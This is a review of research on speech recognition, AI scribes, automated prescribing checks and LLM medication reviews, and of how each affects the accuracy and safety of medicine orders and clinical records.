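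*Polaris* (2024) describes one remedy, a healthcare voice agent that questions patients when it can't identify a medicine they mention. This helps only when the software detects its own uncertainty.

### Earlier tests of voice assistants

*Do you understand the words that are comin outta my mouth?* (Palanica, Thommandram and colleagues, 2019) tested how well household voice assistants recognised the names of the 50 most dispensed drugs in the United States. The researchers recorded 46 people saying "Tell me about" followed by each drug's name, then played the recordings to the assistants. Google Assistant recognised 91.8% of brand names and 84.3% of generic names. Siri recognised 58.5% and 51.2%, and Alexa 54.6% and 45.5%.

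Alexa recognised ibuprofen only 4% of the time, even though it is a commonly used drug, according to Eddy's *Voice assistants for health could use improvement, study finds*. Many of Alexa's errors were nonsense, such as "a tour of staten" for atorvastatin. A prescribing tool would probably reject such errors because they match no drug.

Twelve of the speakers had non-Canadian accents. Alexa recognised 41.7% of the names they said, against 53.0% for speakers with Canadian accents, and Siri had a gap of about eight points. Google's gap was under four points and not statistically significant, but with only 12 such speakers the test could easily have missed a modest difference. Mispronunciation was another difficulty, as participants pronounced only 56% of the generic names fully correctly. Google's accuracy rose to 95.5% for the correctly pronounced recordings. Prescribers say these names more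 often than most people, so their results might be closer to that figure.

Palanica and Fossat (2021), in *Medication Name Comprehension of Intelligent Virtual Assistants*, played the same recordings to the assistants two years later. Siri and Alexa had improved by roughly 10 to 24 points, and the effect of accent was no longer significant. But Google's score for brand names had fallen from 91.8% to 86.0%. A hospital that relies on a recogniser would need to retest it after updates, since a newer version can be worse at recognising drug names.

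### How people mishear drug names

The researchers who listened to the 2019 recordings identified every drug. They knew each name came from a short list, which made the task much easier.

People do far worse with background noise and a wider range of drugs. *Auditory Perception of Drug Names* (Lambert, Dickey and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments from around 2005 in which people heard 197 names, one at a time, over a babble of 20 voices. The researchers filtered the recordings to sound like a telephone call. Pharmacists repeated 39% of the names correctly, family physicians 34% and nurses 29%. Physicians' accuracy rose from 16% when the babble was slightly louder than the name to 50% when the name was clearly louder.

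The researchers used heavy noise and included rare drugs because they wanted many errors to study, so these results don't show that people hear drug names less well than machines. *Frequency and Neighborhood Effects on Auditory Perception of Drug Names in Noise* (Lambert, Luce and colleagues, 2005) reports that many pharmacists found the task similar to their daily struggles with spoken names. But the pharmacists also called it difficult and said the noise differed somewhat from the noise at work.

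Most wrong answers were garbled versions of the right name, but about one in seven of the physicians' errors and almost one in four of the pharmacists' named another real drug. Pharmacists got more names right, but they also gave the name of a wrong real drug more often, in 14.6% of all their answers compared with 9.7% for physicians. This may be because they know more drug names that they could mistake for the one they heard. Software with a longer drug list could make more of these errors for the same reason.

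When people did substitute a real drug, it was usually a more common one. Where the researchers knew how often doctors prescribed both drugs, about nine in ten of the health professionals' substitutions replaced a drug with a more commonly prescribed one. A speech recogniser that favours probable words could have the same bias, so developers should test it on rare drugs whose names sound like those of common drugs.

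Lambert, Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic tests predict real-world drug name confusion error rates*, used laboratory tests to measure how accurately pharmacists and technicians saw, heard and remembered 77 drug names. Names with higher error rates in the tests also had higher error rates in an American pharmacy chain. The correlation was 0.50, so the tests accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the chain's error rates between names. They can still help regulators spot a confusing new name.

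### Adding a camera

When a pharmacist asks what a patient takes, the patient may hold up a box without reading out the label, so an audio recording misses what the label says. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, tested whether a camera would help. Ten pharmacists in Australia acted out medication history interviews in pairs, and the one playing the clinician wore glasses with a built-in camera. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote up 100 interviews twice, once from the video with sound and once from the sound alone.

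| Information | Correct with video and sound | Correct with sound only |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine name | 98% | 80% |
| Strength and form | 97% | 28% |
| Dosing directions | 99% | 91% |
| Reason for taking it | 99% | 99% |
| All items, including patient details and notes | 98% | 81% |

The 28% mostly reflects how seldom anyone said the strength and form aloud, since even a perfect recogniser can't transcribe unspoken details. Adding video cut omissions from 358 to 10, but wrong entries fell only from 52 to 36, a difference that could be due to chance. This matters because a wrong entry may look complete, so people may not question it as they would a blank field. With video, the model still recorded one combination drug as another, a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg, and a patient with a prawn allergy as having no allergies.

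The test favoured video in some respects. Menz and colleagues refined the model's instructions using video recordings, so the sound-only version might have done better with instructions of its own. The rooms were quiet, the labels were new and most of the medicines were common. A camera could still help fill the gaps in medicines lists that weaken interaction checks. It would help less with a new prescription, because the doctor usually has no box to show.

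### Whether the prescriber notices

A wrong name on the screen causes a prescribing error only if the prescriber accepts it. If the software writes the wrong drug in 20 of 1,000 orders and prescribers catch 90% of these mistakes, two wrong orders go through. If a better recogniser makes only ten mistakes in 1,000 orders, but prescribers have come to trust it and catch just half, five wrong orders go through, so the more accurate software leads to more prescribing errors.

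Laboratory tests can measure how often systems make mistakes in capture, but not how often prescribers miss those mistakes. Ray and Barres programmed their callers to correct faulty read-backs, and the pharmacists who marked the video scribe's work had a verified reference to compare it with. A doctor glancing at a summary between patients may see "hydralazine" and read it as the drug they expected. Researchers have to watch prescribers place orders to find out how often that happens.

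## Tests of automated checks on sample prescriptions and past records

Even when software captures the right drug, the automated check may miss a danger or warn about a harmless order. Researchers have two ways to measure these errors without putting patients at risk. In a planted-error test, they write orders for invented patients, include known mistakes and count how many the software catches. In a retrospective review, they run the software on real patients' past records and ask clinicians to judge the results.

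Sample prescriptions contain planted errors with agreed answers, so many hospitals can take the same test and compare scores. However, the test can include only mistakes its designers have thought of, and the invented patients' records lack the gaps and odd combinations that make real prescribing hard. Real records have these, but nobody has marked the errors in them. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, first tried to identify errors from the records by checking whether doctors changed a patient's medicines after a medication review. Within three months, doctors had changed 30.8% of medicines after reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% after reviews coded as finding none. Because these rates were so similar, the codes could not be used to identify errors, and the study had to rely on a clinician's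 judgement.

### Sensitivity and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous orders that trigger a warning, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe orders that do. Instead of the false alarm rate, many papers report specificity, the share of safe orders that trigger no warning. The table shows made-up results for 1,000 orders, of which 50 are dangerous.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
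|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe orders | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All orders | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The check flags 40 of the 50 dangerous orders, a sensitivity of 80%. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe orders, a false alarm rate of 10%, so its specificity is 90%. Only 40 of the 135 warnings (30%) are correct, because safe orders greatly outnumber dangerous ones.

Suppose a researcher tests a check on 500 dangerous orders and 500 safe ones, and it gives 400 correct warnings and 50 false ones. 89% of its warnings would be correct. A test with many planted errors like this can make warnings look much more trustworthy than they would be on a ward, where dangerous orders are rarer.

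### Planted errors in English hospitals

The Leapfrog test is the main planted-error test for American hospitals, and England has a similar one called ePRaSE. *How safe are electronic prescribing systems* (Heed, 2025) analysed the results from 45 hospitals that took ePRaSE between October 2022 and January 2023. Hospital staff entered fictional patients, tried to place risky medication orders for them and recorded what the software did.

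A response counts as good in the test if it is in proportion to the risk. The software should block an extreme-risk order, but a warning is enough for a high-risk one. On average, hospitals had a good response to 49.9% of the orders, ranging from 20% to 73%. At the lowest-scoring hospital, the software did nothing about 69% of the orders. Hospitals that used the same product often got different scores, so how a hospital sets up its software matters as well as which product it buys. Heed notes that American tests have found the same.

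Every hospital had to try five especially dangerous orders. The table shows how many of the 45 hospitals had each response.

| Order | Right response | Right response given | Weaker response | No response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ml of insulin instead of 60 units | Block | 26 | 12 | 5 |
| Insulin glargine with its strength (300 units/ml) entered as the dose | Block | 6 | 29 | 10 |
| Methotrexate every day | Block | 22 | 19 | 4 |
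| Trimethoprim for a patient on methotrexate | Warn | 2 | 31 | 11 |
| Valproate for a patient who could become pregnant | Warn | 31 | 0 | 12 |

In 42 of the 221 tests with a valid result (19%), the order went through with no response from the software. In another of the 221, the software blocked valproate when a warning would have been enough. Four further tests had no valid result. The test orders contained serious mistakes. At the usual strength, 60 ml of insulin contains 6,000 units, a hundred times the intended dose. Patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. For the three orders that the software should have blocked, a prescriber could have gone ahead in 79 of 133 valid tests (59%), although usually after some lesser safeguard.

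The systems did best on allergies, with a good response to 74% of orders, and on duplicate orders, with 70%. They did worse when a check needed information from elsewhere in the record, with 38% for drugs that conflicted with a disease, 30% for drugs that conflicted with a laboratory result and 28% for missing medicines that the patient needed. Only 16 of the 59 hospitals that described their software had connected it to their laboratory system.

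Some of the failures were due to testers' mistakes. Heed watched one tester record a patient with an allergy as having none. Another, a pharmacist, was supposed to test a daily methotrexate order but entered the correct weekly dose out of habit. In both cases, the software had no error to flag. But one tester used a trial version with warnings that the hospital had switched off for its doctors, which would inflate the score.

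Hospitals with more good responses also tended to have more excessive ones (a correlation of 0.56), and researchers have linked high Leapfrog scores to more nuisance warnings. One tester told Heed that a hospital could do well by turning every warning on, but that this would make the software "almost unusable". The test also misses some safeguards that don't rely on warnings. At one hospital, for example, doctors choose antibiotics by infection from a menu that supplies the right dose and frequency, but the testers had to order the antibiotic by name, so they never reached that menu.

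### A language model and 277 NHS patients

Normand and colleagues, several of whom work for the British government's AI team, tested whether a large language model could review all of a patient's medicines. They used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The model received each patient's coded history in date order, listed any problems with the medicines and proposed what to do. It could not look anything up in a drug reference.

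The researchers had access to the records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. They set aside 200,000 of these patients and chose 300 in three groups:

- 100 patients matched a recognised sign of unsafe prescribing, such as a beta-blocker in asthma.
- 100 patients had no such sign but resembled the first group in age, sex, number of medicines and recent contact with their general practice.
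- 100 patients also had no such sign. The model had flagged half of them as needing a change and had not flagged the other half.

The evaluation covered 277 patients after 23 were excluded for poor data. An experienced clinician read each patient's record alongside the model's review and judged whether the review was correct.

The clinician found a problem in 206 of the 277 patients, and the model flagged all 206, a sensitivity of 100%. It identified exactly the right problems in 121 of them, and for 71 of those 121 it also proposed a fully correct action. The clinician found no problem in the other 71 patients, and the model also found none in 59 of them, a specificity of 83.1%. Overall, the model got the whole review right for 130 patients, or 46.9%.

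The perfect sensitivity is probably an overestimate. The clinician could see the model's answer while judging it, which makes agreement more likely. The model's answers also changed when the researchers ran it again. It dropped the flag for 3.6% of the patients it had first flagged, and it flagged 37% of those it had first passed. The researchers estimate that a new run would match the clinician's verdicts for about 88% of patients, compared with 95.7% for the run the clinician saw, and would miss about seven of the 206 patients with a problem.

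A model that flags many patients will also miss few, and this one flagged 46% of patients with no recognised sign of unsafe prescribing. The clinician agreed with nine in ten of the flags they reviewed in this group, but a general practice using the model this way would get a list of nearly half its adult patients and would need a way to decide whom to see first.

The study also allows a rough comparison between the model and fixed rules, because rules had picked out the first group of patients. After the researchers discarded two faulty rules, 73 of these patients remained, and the clinician thought 30% of them did not need the change that the rule implied. The clinician agreed with all nine warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers in patients with a peptic ulcer, but with only six of ten about beta-blockers in patients with asthma. Where the clinician agreed with the rule, the model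 had flagged every patient but had named the specific danger in only 83% of cases. The rules raised some needless concerns and the model missed some dangers that a simple rule had found, which is a good reason to use both.

### Why context was harder than drug knowledge

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five patterns.

| Pattern | Failures | Example |
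|---|---|---|
| Too much confidence when the facts were uncertain | 51 | Advised pausing methotrexate without consulting the specialist who manages it |
| Following a guideline that did not suit the patient | 49 | Advised restarting four types of heart medicine that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding how care works in Britain | 30 | Treated 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg ramipril as a duplicate, when the patient needed both to make up 3.75 mg |
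| Wrong facts | 25 | Described a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate as an opioid |
| A sensible aim with an unsafe way of reaching it | 23 | Advised stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually |

Only the 25 factual errors (14%) were mainly about drug knowledge. The other 153 were about applying that knowledge to a particular patient.

One likely reason is that drug facts are the same for everyone and appear in many published sources, while a doctor's reason for prescribing a drug may appear only in a letter or typed note, and the model received neither. For example, it advised a 76-year-old woman with heart failure to stop verapamil immediately. Verapamil can worsen heart failure, but her doctor had prescribed it to control her heart rate because she also had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A safe change would have required a replacement and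 probably a call to a specialist. The clinician rated this as the only failure that could have caused severe harm. Following the advice would have caused mild harm or none in about 92% of the failures.

The researchers' instructions probably made the model more overconfident. They required it to propose a specific action that would remove the danger, and ruled out vague advice or a referral with no further action. The model also had to answer in one attempt and could not ask for more information, whereas a pharmacist who was unsure would phone to ask.

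The clinician had the same record as the model, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. The model was also told that doctors often use two prescriptions to make up one dose, and instructed to consider whether a patient was near the end of life, but it still made both kinds of mistake. A conventional duplicate check could make the ramipril mistake too, because it only checks whether the same drug appears twice.

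The six-to-one ratio of contextual to factual errors depends partly on how the researchers sorted them. Nine of the failures they classed as overconfidence were missed dangers, such as methotrexate prescribed without the folic acid that protects against its side effects. These look more like gaps in drug knowledge. Counting them as factual errors would still leave about four contextual errors for every factual one.

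The researchers also scored other models automatically, from 0 to 1. The main model scored 0.46, and gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family, scored 0.33. Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.20, and MedGemma, its medically trained version, scored 0.24. The secure computer system that held the records could not run the largest models. Today's leading models are much stronger than any of these, so the 46.9% is a poor guide to their performance. Better reasoning should help models handle tapering a drug or recognise a split dose, but they would still lack any reasons missing from the record.

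### Textbook prescriptions and pharmacists

Models do better when a question contains all the information needed to answer it. In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) created RxBench, a set of 2,259 questions about prescription errors from Chinese textbooks for clinical pharmacists. They tested 18 models, most of them released between late 2024 and mid-2025. They also gave 100 of the questions to 27 pharmacists from three hospitals, who had two hours and no reference books.

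| Type of question | Pharmacists, by rank | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| One correct option (51 questions) | 83% to 90% correct | Grok 4, 94% |
| Several correct options (10 questions) | 20% to 23% fully correct | Qwen3-235B, 80% |
| Written review of a prescription (39 questions) | 0.25 to 0.32 out of 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.43 |

The large gap in the second row comes from just ten questions, and an answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong ones. The pharmacists usually found some of the right options, so on a score that gave partial credit they got 0.74 to 0.77, while the best models got more than 0.94.

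The written questions most closely resemble a pharmacist's work. The test-taker read the patient's details and the prescription, named the type of error and suggested a correction. An answer that named the wrong type scored zero. The best model beat the average score of every rank of pharmacist but got less than half the available marks. Yang and colleagues then trained a mid-ranked model, Qwen3-32B, on about 2,500 more textbook cases, and it moved to first place on the full set of written questions. It may have become better at finding errors, but it may also have learned how these textbooks classify and word them.

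RxBench is good evidence that 2025 models knew as much about prescribing rules as pharmacists working from memory, and often more. Models had improved rapidly. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which GPT-4 averaged 5.23 on prescription review and pharmacists averaged 9.90. But pharmacists at work can look up a dose, open the rest of the record or ring the doctor, and a textbook case requires none of this. The NHS study used different models and a different scoring method, so comparing the results doesn't show exactly how much harder real records are. The types of error in the NHS study suggest why a model could do well on RxBench and still struggle with real records.

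A hospital would be more likely to give its pharmacists a model than to replace them with one, so how well the two perform together matters more than which performs better alone. Yang and colleagues mention a 2024 test by Ong and colleagues of a model that could consult reference material. When the model worked with a pharmacist in "copilot" mode, accuracy was only 54.1% on 61 faulty prescriptions from 23 complex cases, though the cases were harder and the model older than those in RxBench.

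### Asking an AI tool for a dose

Many clinicians also ask AI tools about a dose before they write the order. OpenEvidence answers medical questions with references to research, and its maker claims that almost two-thirds of American physicians use it. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study in which Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found mistakes in the tool's doses for a heart medicine, including one that was dangerously high. When asked about managing a miscarriage, the tool summarised research that did not apply.

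That second error is easy to miss because the research is real. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 references that the tool gave in response to 150 questions and confirmed none as invented, but they did not check whether the references supported the answers. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a note by medical librarians in Wisconsin, notes that earlier research had largely overlooked how accurately the tool summarises its sources. A doctor who finds that a reference is genuine would still have to read the paper to find out whether it fits the patient.

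The Wisconsin study shows that OpenEvidence can make serious errors, but a few chosen questions can't show how often it does. Another small study, *User Beware*, suggests that OpenEvidence is more reliable than general chatbots on at least one task. Several people asked six AI tools to work out doses for patients with poor kidney function. OpenEvidence agreed with the research literature 94.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% each for Copilot, Claude and Perplexity, 50% for ChatGPT and 27.9% for Gemini.

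The results depended heavily on the answer key. When the researchers compared the same answers with Lexicomp, a widely used drug reference, OpenEvidence's agreement fell to 72.3% and Claude's to 27.7%. The tools also gave different doses when the same person repeated a question. The recommended daily dose varied by an average of 50% for OpenEvidence and 469% for ChatGPT. The models underlying all six products change often, so the ranking could soon be out of date.

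In October 2026 Doximity, which sells AI tools to clinicians, published a comparison of its new dose-checking tool with general AI models. Doximity found that its own tool did better and that the others made many errors, according to *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026). The result is believable, since a tool built to check doses should have an advantage over a general chatbot. But Doximity was testing its own product and had an interest in choosing questions that suited it, so hospitals should want to see the result repeated by a group with no commercial interest in the outcome.

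### When the check receives the wrong drug

All of these tests gave the software the right drug names. A smartphone app from Bangladesh shows what can happen when an earlier step gets a name wrong. Many rural clinics there keep no patient records, and doctors write prescriptions by hand. Abdullah and Mamun (2026), in *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions*, built an app that photographs the prescription, reads each medicine, finds its ingredients and looks up every pair in a list of 190,421 known interactions. The app reads handwriting instead of speech, but a spoken order would go through the same kind of lookup.

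In one test, the app read "Napa", a brand of paracetamol, as a morphine syrup and gave three warnings about interactions with morphine. A doctor could spot this mistake because morphine was not on the prescription. But a doctor would have no such clue if a misreading removed a warning, as when software mistakes penicillin for penicillamine.

The app asks the user to confirm a name when a match is less certain, but this did not always prevent errors. It suggested "Relaxo", a muscle relaxant, for a line that read "Rolac", a painkiller. Abdullah, who was playing the doctor, tapped "Yes", and the app then warned of an interaction between the muscle relaxant and another drug. He had built the app and knew the test images, so a busy doctor might well make this mistake more often. Across 30 prescriptions the app gave 14 interaction warnings, and at least four of them came from these two errors.

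The developers could reduce wrong readings by making the app accept a name only when it was very confident. They tried this on 89 lines of real handwriting whose brand names were in the app's dictionary:

| Setting | Right ingredient accepted | Wrong ingredient accepted | Left for the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 44.9% | 7.9% | 47.2% |
| Stricter | 36.0% | 2.2% | 61.8% |

They chose the stricter setting. The doctor has more to confirm or read, but fewer wrong drugs slip into the interaction check unnoticed.

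The app displays "Good to go" only if it has identified every medicine line and found no conflict. Otherwise, it lists the lines that the doctor must check. Of the 30 prescriptions, two got the all-clear, seven produced warnings, and the other 21 had at least one line that the app could not read. A prescription marked "Good to go" may still contain an interaction, because 48% of the ingredients in the app's dictionary do not appear in its interaction list.

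## Experiments with prescribers using voice and other new ways of ordering

Several research teams have watched clinicians use new prescribing and record-keeping tools on fictional patients. Among the teams described here, only the Grenoble team had people order medicines by voice. Other evidence on speech comes from record-keeping tasks, and the best evidence on redesigned ordering comes from experiments without speech.

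### The Grenoble trial

Kocabiyikoglu and colleagues ran their trial from January to October 2021. Because of the pandemic, the 55 participants joined remotely and installed the app on their own Android phones. About a quarter were physicians, and just over a third were other experts, mostly pharmacists. The rest had no training in prescribing and came from the laboratory or the researchers' social circles.

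The researchers wanted the experts to choose their own words, as they would on a ward, so they drew some of the prescriptions as pictograms for the experts to turn into spoken orders. One showed the name Modopar, a drug for Parkinson's disease, with a picture of a capsule and a calendar for taking one capsule each morning for a week, then one in the morning and one in the evening for another week, then three a day for two months. Each expert worked from ten pictograms and read aloud ten written prescriptions, while the untrained participants read aloud 20 written prescriptions.

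| Measure | Untrained readers | Physicians | Other experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 86% | 76% | 72% |
| Average time per session | 47.16 seconds | 66.15 seconds | 35.64 seconds |
| Average turns per session | 3.5 | 4.28 | 3.01 |
| Drug capture | 82% | 87% | 95% |

A turn is one action by the user, such as speaking or tapping, and the system's response.

The untrained readers had the highest success rate, probably because they only had to read out well-formed prescriptions, while the experts also had to interpret the pictograms and decide which details to give first. But the untrained readers had the lowest drug capture rate, perhaps because they found some drug names hard to pronounce.

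Success also depended on persistence. Physicians and untrained readers made more effort than the other experts to correct details that the software had got wrong. Participants aged 60 or over succeeded in 87% of tasks and took 64 seconds on average, while those aged 18 to 28 succeeded in 74% and took 37 seconds. The software captured the drug less often for the older group (80% against 92%), but the younger participants got frustrated and gave up sooner, as a busy doctor might.

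Among the other experts, the software captured the drug in 95% of sessions, but only 72% of tasks succeeded. This suggests that most of their failures came later, when they had to supply or correct the remaining details. The untrained readers' success rate was higher than their drug capture rate, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. The researchers may have counted restarted sessions differently for the two rates.

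Kocabiyikoglu and colleagues report task success, but not how many confirmed prescriptions contained a wrong drug or dose, which a hospital would need to know to judge safety. The trial had no real patients and no typed orders for comparison, so it did not test allergy checks, traceability or error reduction, as the researchers acknowledge. They also don't know whether ordering would still be quick enough if doctors had to respond to warnings about a patient. They compare their times with published averages of 65 and 69 seconds for typed orders, but those figures come from different software, users and prescriptions.

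The current version might do better because, after the trial, the team added a new language model to label the details in each order. On the trial's recordings, the model's F-score, which accounts for both missed and wrong labels, was 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for older methods. The team has not yet tested whether the new model leads to more successful sessions.

### Speech and keyboard in emergency departments

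Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera (2018), in *Evaluating the Efficiency and Safety of Speech Recognition*, report two experiments that compared speech with typing. Speech did badly in the first, which they published in 2017, so they fixed technical faults that might have been the cause and repeated the experiment.

Each experiment involved 35 emergency department doctors in Sydney, and 13 doctors took part in both. The doctors used a commercial record system and had already been trained in it and its speech software. In a simple task, they assigned themselves to a patient and recorded an assessment. In a complex task, they looked up the patient's vital signs and noted the latest blood glucose level, then added a diagnosis, an order and a discharge note. Every doctor did both types of task with a keyboard and mouse and with speech, in random order. The table leaves out minor typographical errors.

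| Measure | 2017 experiment: keyboard | 2017 experiment: speech | Repeat: keyboard | Repeat: speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, simple task | 112 seconds | 131 seconds | 126 seconds | 127 seconds |
| Average time, complex task | 170 seconds | 202 seconds | 192 seconds | 224 seconds |
| Errors | 32 | 138 | 26 | 137 |
| Errors with potential for major harm | 13 | 50 | 9 | 43 |

Before repeating the experiment, the researchers identified 33 problems, updated the software, rewrote the voice commands and improved the connection between the speech program and the record system. Eleven types of error then disappeared, including opening the wrong patient's record. But the total number of errors with speech barely changed, and complex tasks still took about 17% longer than with a keyboard. The doctors also found speech harder to use, with a usability score of 61 out of 100, compared with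 67 for the keyboard (Hodgson, 2022, *Evaluating the use of speech recognition for electronic health record documentation*).

These results are weaker evidence about prescribing than they first appear, because only the complex task included an order. That order was probably for a laboratory test, since doctors' mistakes with it included a wrong collection date. In the repeat, nearly all the extra errors with potential for major harm came from the simple task, where doctors made 35 with speech and one with the keyboard. In the complex task, they made eight with each method. In the 2017 experiment, however, doctors made 21 such errors with speech in the complex task and 11 with the keyboard.

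Most of the errors with speech also had a technical cause. In the repeat experiment, Hodgson and colleagues linked 98 errors with speech and one with the keyboard to the software, the hardware or the connection between systems. They concluded that adding speech to a record system designed for a keyboard and mouse was unlikely to be safe or efficient. They suggested that speech suits long passages of text better than moving around the software or choosing items from menus. This kind of speech tool may therefore be poorly suited to ordering medicines, which usually involves choosing from menus. The Grenoble prototype avoids much of this difficulty by searching for the product automatically.

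### Newer speech systems

A later experiment in Aachen, Germany, had the opposite result. In *Standardized Comparison of Voice-Based Information and Documentation Systems to Established Systems*, Peine, Gronholz and colleagues (2023) tested a voice assistant called Mona with 60 doctors, nurses and senior medical students who had intensive care experience. Each participant did six tasks with Mona, with a typed record system and on paper, in random order and in a noisy room. Several tasks involved medicines, but participants recorded doses as given rather than prescribing them.

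Participants were much faster with Mona than with the typed system, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations. They also made fewer errors, a smaller difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. Their ratings of mental workload did not differ significantly between the two systems.

The tasks suited a voice assistant. One instruction was "Document 300 mg amiodarone IV now", which participants could repeat to Mona almost word for word. With the typed system, they had to find the right screen and fields. In practice, though, a prescriber normally starts with a patient's problem and has to decide on the drug and dose. Mona also had a directional microphone. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with Clinomic, the company that makes Mona.

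Software design may explain much of the difference between the Sydney and Aachen results. The Sydney doctors used speech to operate screens built for a mouse, while Mona was built for speech and prompted users for any missing information. If so, the Aachen result supports spoken dialogue systems but provides little evidence about the effect of adding dictation to an existing order form.

Speech recognisers make fewer errors than they did when the Sydney doctors did their tasks in 2015 and 2016, and large language models can now interpret loosely worded requests. The 2025 review *The impact of using AI-powered voice-to-text technology for clinical documentation* includes a test with simulated consultations in which newer tools documented the patient's history 2.7 times as fast as typing and dictation. Speed matters less for a medicine order, which is only a few words long. Drug names remain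 difficult, as the 2026 tests of voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI showed.

The review also reports that, in re-enacted consultations, Google's speech recogniser got 11.8% of words wrong and Amazon's 12.8%. But they misrecognised 94.7% and 98.7%, respectively, of the clinically important sounds that are not words, such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh". This weakness would affect ambient drafting tools, because a patient may well answer "uh-uh" when a doctor asks about allergies. Those recognisers date from around 2021, so developers should repeat the test with current ones.

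Most studies of newer tools took place in controlled settings, according to *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* (2026). *Clinical Barriers to Hands-Free, Eyes-Free Voice Input for Nursing Records* (2026) followed nurses through real procedures and compared their spoken entries with handwritten ones. The nurses entered 50% to 100% of the target items by voice before a procedure, but at most 12% afterwards. Both periods were busy, but the nurses had more items to record afterwards. They also often stepped away from the patient or doctor to speak to the phone. Researchers need to check whether doctors would speak their orders at the bedside or also step away.

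### The Vanderbilt assistant

Clinicians may like a voice tool even when it makes mistakes. In *Vanderbilt Electronic Health Record Voice Assistant Supports Clinicians*, Kumah-Crystal, Lehmann and colleagues (2024) tested an assistant that finds and summarises information in a patient's record. For example, a doctor can ask for a patient's last HbA1c result (a measure of blood sugar over recent months) and get a spoken answer with text or a graph.

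Ten physicians and four nurse practitioners from Vanderbilt's children's hormone clinic tried six functions of the assistant, including summaries of weight and blood pressure and an alert about a thyroid test. They gave it an average usability score of 81, where 68 is about average for software, even though it sometimes misunderstood requests, responded slowly or read the "I" in "Type I diabetes" as a letter instead of the number one. Nine of the 14 were willing to use it as it was, provided that its developers kept improving it.

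The participants did not order medicines or do the same searches by hand, so the test doesn't show whether the assistant saves time or prevents errors. The assistant could still help with prescribing, because a doctor who can ask about a patient's kidney function without leaving the order may be more likely to check it. But the answer would have to be complete and accurate, and eight of the 14 participants wanted the developers to add medicines and how patients take them to the main summary.

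Kumah-Crystal and colleagues designed the assistant before large language models were available. Those models have made spoken ordering much easier to build, but clinicians do not appear to have placed medicine orders by voice in any experiment from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have instead tested how well the models find orders in recorded speech. In *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction*, Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) describe a competition in which six teams used language models to extract orders from conversations between doctors and patients. They call it the first challenge of its kind.

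For now, hospitals may have to run experiments with their own prescribers. ECRI's *Can we ensure medication safety with the use of speech recognition software* advises them to set up a team to test how accurately the software transcribes drug names, including sound-alike pairs such as clonazepam and clobazam. It also recommends running simulations and suggests searching systematically for points where the process could fail.

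### Starting with the patient's illness

Two other experiments, neither using speech, changed how prescribers choose a drug and dose. Both tested indication-based prescribing, which links each order to the reason for the drug.

In most systems, a doctor who wants to treat gout has to decide on a drug and search for its name. Garabedian, Wright and colleagues (2019) tested an American prototype that works differently in *Comparison of a Prototype for Indications-Based Prescribing With 2 Commercial Prescribing Systems*. With the prototype, the doctor can enter "gout" or select it from the patient's list of problems. The software then shows suitable drugs in green, alternatives in yellow and drugs to avoid in red. This list takes account of guidelines, insurance, allergies, other medicines and kidney function. When the doctor picks a drug, the software fills in a suggested dose and frequency.

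The researchers tested the prototype with 30 doctors and two physician assistants, who each treated four invented patients with it and four with the commercial system they used at work. Most had used their commercial system for more than two years, but they saw only a two-minute demonstration of the prototype. Pharmacists judged whether each order was wrong without knowing which system had produced it.

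*Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool* (Feather, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) is a London study of Touchdose, which calculates a dose from the drug, its indication and the patient's details. Twenty doctors and four prescribing pharmacists each completed five orders with Touchdose and five with the hospital's usual resources, with the first method chosen at random. The orders were deliberately difficult. Some required the patient's ideal weight or body surface area, and most involved less common drugs so that participants could not rely on memory.

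| Result | American prototype | London tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders with the usual system | 38 of 128 (29.7%) | 34 of 120 (28.3%) |
| Wrong orders with the new tool | 7 of 128 (5.5%) | 8 of 120 (6.7%) |
| Time with the usual system | 3.4 and 2.9 minutes (averages for two systems) | 3.3 minutes (median) |
| Time with the new tool | 1.8 minutes (average) | 2.7 minutes (median) |

Error rates fell by about 80% in the American test and 75% in London, and orders took less time. The American prototype also required less than half as many clicks as one commercial system and about half as many as the other. Participants looked up outside references in about 30% of cases with the prototype, compared with nearly 60% with the commercial systems.

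The experiments probably overstate how much these tools would help in practice. The American researchers built their prototype around the same eight conditions they used in the test, so it always had relevant advice to offer. A working system would need reliable advice on hundreds of conditions, and someone would have to keep it up to date. The London test used unusual drugs and difficult calculations, so a dose calculator had more errors to prevent than it would with routine orders. At least one of the London researchers was affiliated with Dosium, the company behind Touchdose, but pharmacists judged the possible errors without knowing which method had produced them, which reduces the risk of biased scoring.

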